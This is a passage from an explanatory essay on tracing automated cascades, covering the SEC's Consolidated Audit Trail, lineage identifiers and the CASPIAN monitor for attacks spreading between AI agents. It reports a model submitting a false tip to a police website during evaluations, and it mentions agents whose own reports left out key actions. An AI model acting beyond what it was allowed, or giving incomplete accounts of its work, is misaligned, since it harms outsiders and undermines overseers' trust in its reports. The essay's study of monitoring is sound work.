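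The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers shares and listed options but not futures. If it had existed in 2010, it would have shown when firms withdrew their offers to buy Accenture shares, though not why. It would not have contained the order to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, so regulators would still have had to combine it with the futures exchange's records.

Because clocks differ, a record could also place a reaction before the event that caused it. A rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two clocks could each meet that limit and still differ by 100 milliseconds, which is more than ten times as long as Nasdaq orders took to follow Chicago prices in 2010.

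### What the CAT cost, and who objects

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Their 2026 budget was about $156 million, after the SEC and the exchanges took steps to cut costs.

The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. The 2025 budget was about 4.4 times the estimate. If records and events are comparable units, volume was more than ten times the forecast, so the cost per record was lower than planned. Much of the overrun came from automated trading, which produced far more activity than expected.

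Industry groups also blame how the exchanges ran the system. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, complains of insular decisions and flawed funding. A federal appeals court threw out one funding arrangement in 2025. The SEC approved another in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

The privacy objection is that one database would let the government, or a thief, see what millions of people buy and sell. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that trade groups used the word "Orwellian". The SEC has largely stopped requiring identifying details. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for the names and addresses of US individuals. In January 2026 it made both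 changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the older data.

The CAT still gives each customer a code, which lets regulators follow one customer's trading across several brokers. They have to ask a broker to learn who the customer is. This slows investigations, but a thief who copied the database would not get a list of names.

Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* that the American Securities Association, a leading opponent of the CAT, cited a leak of SEC case files as a reason to remove investors' identifiers from it. The leak is evidence that the SEC can lose sensitive data, but the files did not come from the CAT.

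On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as before. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, puts the saving at more than $100 million a year. Subtracting that from the 2026 budget of $156 million would leave a cost below the original estimate, so the saving probably includes cuts already made. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, although the plan would give the database to the SEC, whose leak the association had criticised.

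Until the rule changes, 29 exchanges and associations remain responsible for the CAT. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The SEC has set no date for a final rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

### Why an agent's honest report can miss a cascade

Suppose a café's AI agent has to ask 40 suppliers for their new price lists. It emails them all at 17:00, checks at 17:02 that no email has failed, and ends its task by reporting that it sent 40 requests without errors.

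At 17:05 a supplier's help desk opens a ticket and sends a confirmation to the café's shared mailbox. The mailbox's autoresponder replies with the café's opening hours, and the help desk opens another ticket for that reply. If this repeats every ten seconds, the help desk has 5,760 tickets by 9:05 the next morning.

The agent's report was true when written and remains true, but it ends at 17:02, and nothing calls the language model again to revise it. Even if the task had lasted all night, the agent might have seen only its own outgoing mail. The café's owner could easily read "without errors" as a statement about everything the emails led to.

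An action can go undiscovered for much longer than one night. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described a wider set of such cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

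The tip ended up marked as spam, and there is no sign that it set off further automated reactions, so this was a late discovery and not a loop. But if the action had started an exchange like Ana's and Ben's, with a message every five seconds, the two-month delay would have allowed about a million messages.

### Carrying lineage from one organisation to the next

Several proposed measures would make such chains easier to trace. An agent identifier, such as Chuang and Gustafsson's Agent-of line for email, gives a victim someone to contact. But it does not show which earlier message the agent was reacting to, even if two agents exchange 46,000 emails and label every one correctly.

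A shared request identifier does show this. In the earlier example, where the café's order led to a florist's missing delivery, each message could carry a number for the whole chain, its own number and the number of the message that caused it.

| Message | Chain | Own number | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café orders rolls from the bakery | 7F3 | 1 | none |
| The bakery orders flour from the mill | 7F3 | 2 | 1 |
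| The mill books a truck from the haulage firm | 7F3 | 3 | 2 |
| The haulage firm cancels the florist's delivery | 7F3 | 4 | 3 |

The florist receives only the last message but can ask the haulage firm about number 3, then the mill about number 2, and so on. If the mill refuses to answer, the florist can't trace the chain any further, because it has no way of knowing that the bakery was involved. An authority that could demand every record with the chain number 7F3 would not have this problem. The SEC can require exchanges and brokers to report to the CAT, but no regulator has a list of everyone who runs an AI agent.

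The mill also has a legitimate reason to refuse, since answering would reveal one of its customers. Random numbers alone reveal nothing, but anyone who collected many firms' logs could work out who trades with whom. The CAT's current arrangement suggests a compromise in which the shared record contains only codes, and each firm keeps the names and releases them only to someone with the authority to request them.

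Adding a few numbers to a message costs almost nothing, but storing and searching the records is expensive, as the CAT's budgets show. To save money, each firm could keep the records of one chain in a hundred. But if four firms handled a chain and chose their samples independently, the chance that all four kept its records would be one in 100 million. To keep the same chains, they would all have to base the choice on the shared chain number, and they would still lose 99% of rare, large cascades.

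Some reactions are not triggered by a message that could carry an identifier. bordeebook's program responded to a price on a public page. In 2010, trading programs responded to prices formed by thousands of trades, and in the AWS outage, lease requests failed because a queue was too long. A useful record of such a reaction would include the value the program read, the time and the rule it applied. With one line from bordeebook's log showing profnath's price and the markup, Eisen would not have needed to watch the prices for days.

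Incident reporting doesn't need identifiers, and a report can include reasons that logs leave out. But someone has to notice the incident first, and a firm that sees only its own losses may not think them worth reporting. If the law required reports only for losses above $10,000, a cascade that cost 1,000 firms $500 each would do $500,000 of damage, and no firm would have to report it.

### Inferring influence from logs

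If no identifier connects two actions, software can try to infer the connection. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) presents a program that monitors a group of AI agents for attacks that spread from one to another. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. For every pair of agents that can affect each other, it makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and the running of tasks.

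The estimates form a table of influences. The program calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence. The gap between them is 1 − λ₂/λ₁. If λ₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one turn while λ₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.45, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.25. The program treats a shrinking gap, together with growth in both λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂, as the first sign of a cascade. If the pattern has also changed abruptly or spread across several channels, and there is a strong enough path through the group, the program raises an alarm at once. Otherwise it waits and checks whether the signs persist.

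After an alarm, the program labels the agent with the most outgoing influence at the start as the origin. The amplifier is the agent that passes on the most influence relative to what it receives, and the bridge is the agent with the largest product of influence received and influence passed on.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, and ran each scenario in four agent frameworks. In AutoGen, at a setting that allowed false alarms in 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks overall and 79.2% within five turns. The best other method that worked during a run detected 64.5%, and a language model that read the complete record afterwards detected 71.3%. CASPIAN identified the correct origin in up to 86% of cases and the bridge in 65% to 73%.

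A false-alarm rate of 5% would be a burden in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in the tests. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 50 false alarms and 0.87 real ones on average, so about one alarm in 59 would be real.

Venkatesh and colleagues call the influence causal but define it as the ability to predict, so one agent can appear to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose the agents of two cafés can message each other, and both order more rolls when the weather forecast is good. If one always reads the forecast a few minutes earlier, its orders will predict the other's, even if neither has ever reacted to the other. The formula accounts for the second agent's own past but not for a third source that both agents follow. An operator could test the connection by holding back the first café's orders for a day and checking whether the second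 café's orders change.

The program also needs the logs of every agent in the group, so it could follow a chain from the café to the florist only if all the firms shared their records. Lineage proposals lack that cooperation too. Because the test cases were deliberate attacks, they are weak evidence of how well the program would detect an accidental loop between two support agents.

### What an agent could truthfully record

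An agent can make its own part of a chain easier to reconstruct without anyone else's cooperation. After the 40 emails to suppliers, it could leave a record like this one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Sent 40 emails asking for price lists at 17:00 |
| Reason | A request from the café's owner at 16:55 |
| Automated recipients it knows of | One help desk that confirms every message; unknown for the other 39 addresses |
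| When it stopped looking | 17:02, with no replies or failures by then |
| What it could not see | The shared mailbox that receives the replies, and anything the suppliers' programs did next |

The owner would learn from this that replies were going to a mailbox nobody had checked. Anyone checking at 17:30 would have found about 150 tickets instead of 5,760. The record also does not claim that the emails had no further effects, which the agent could not know.

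The software around the agent should fill in the action and the times from its own logs. A record that depends entirely on the model could omit the action that matters most, as happened in many of Jha and colleagues' test runs. The model is better placed to list the recipients and the blind spots, but it can list only the gaps it can identify. In this example, it could report that it could not see the shared mailbox, but not that an autoresponder was running there.
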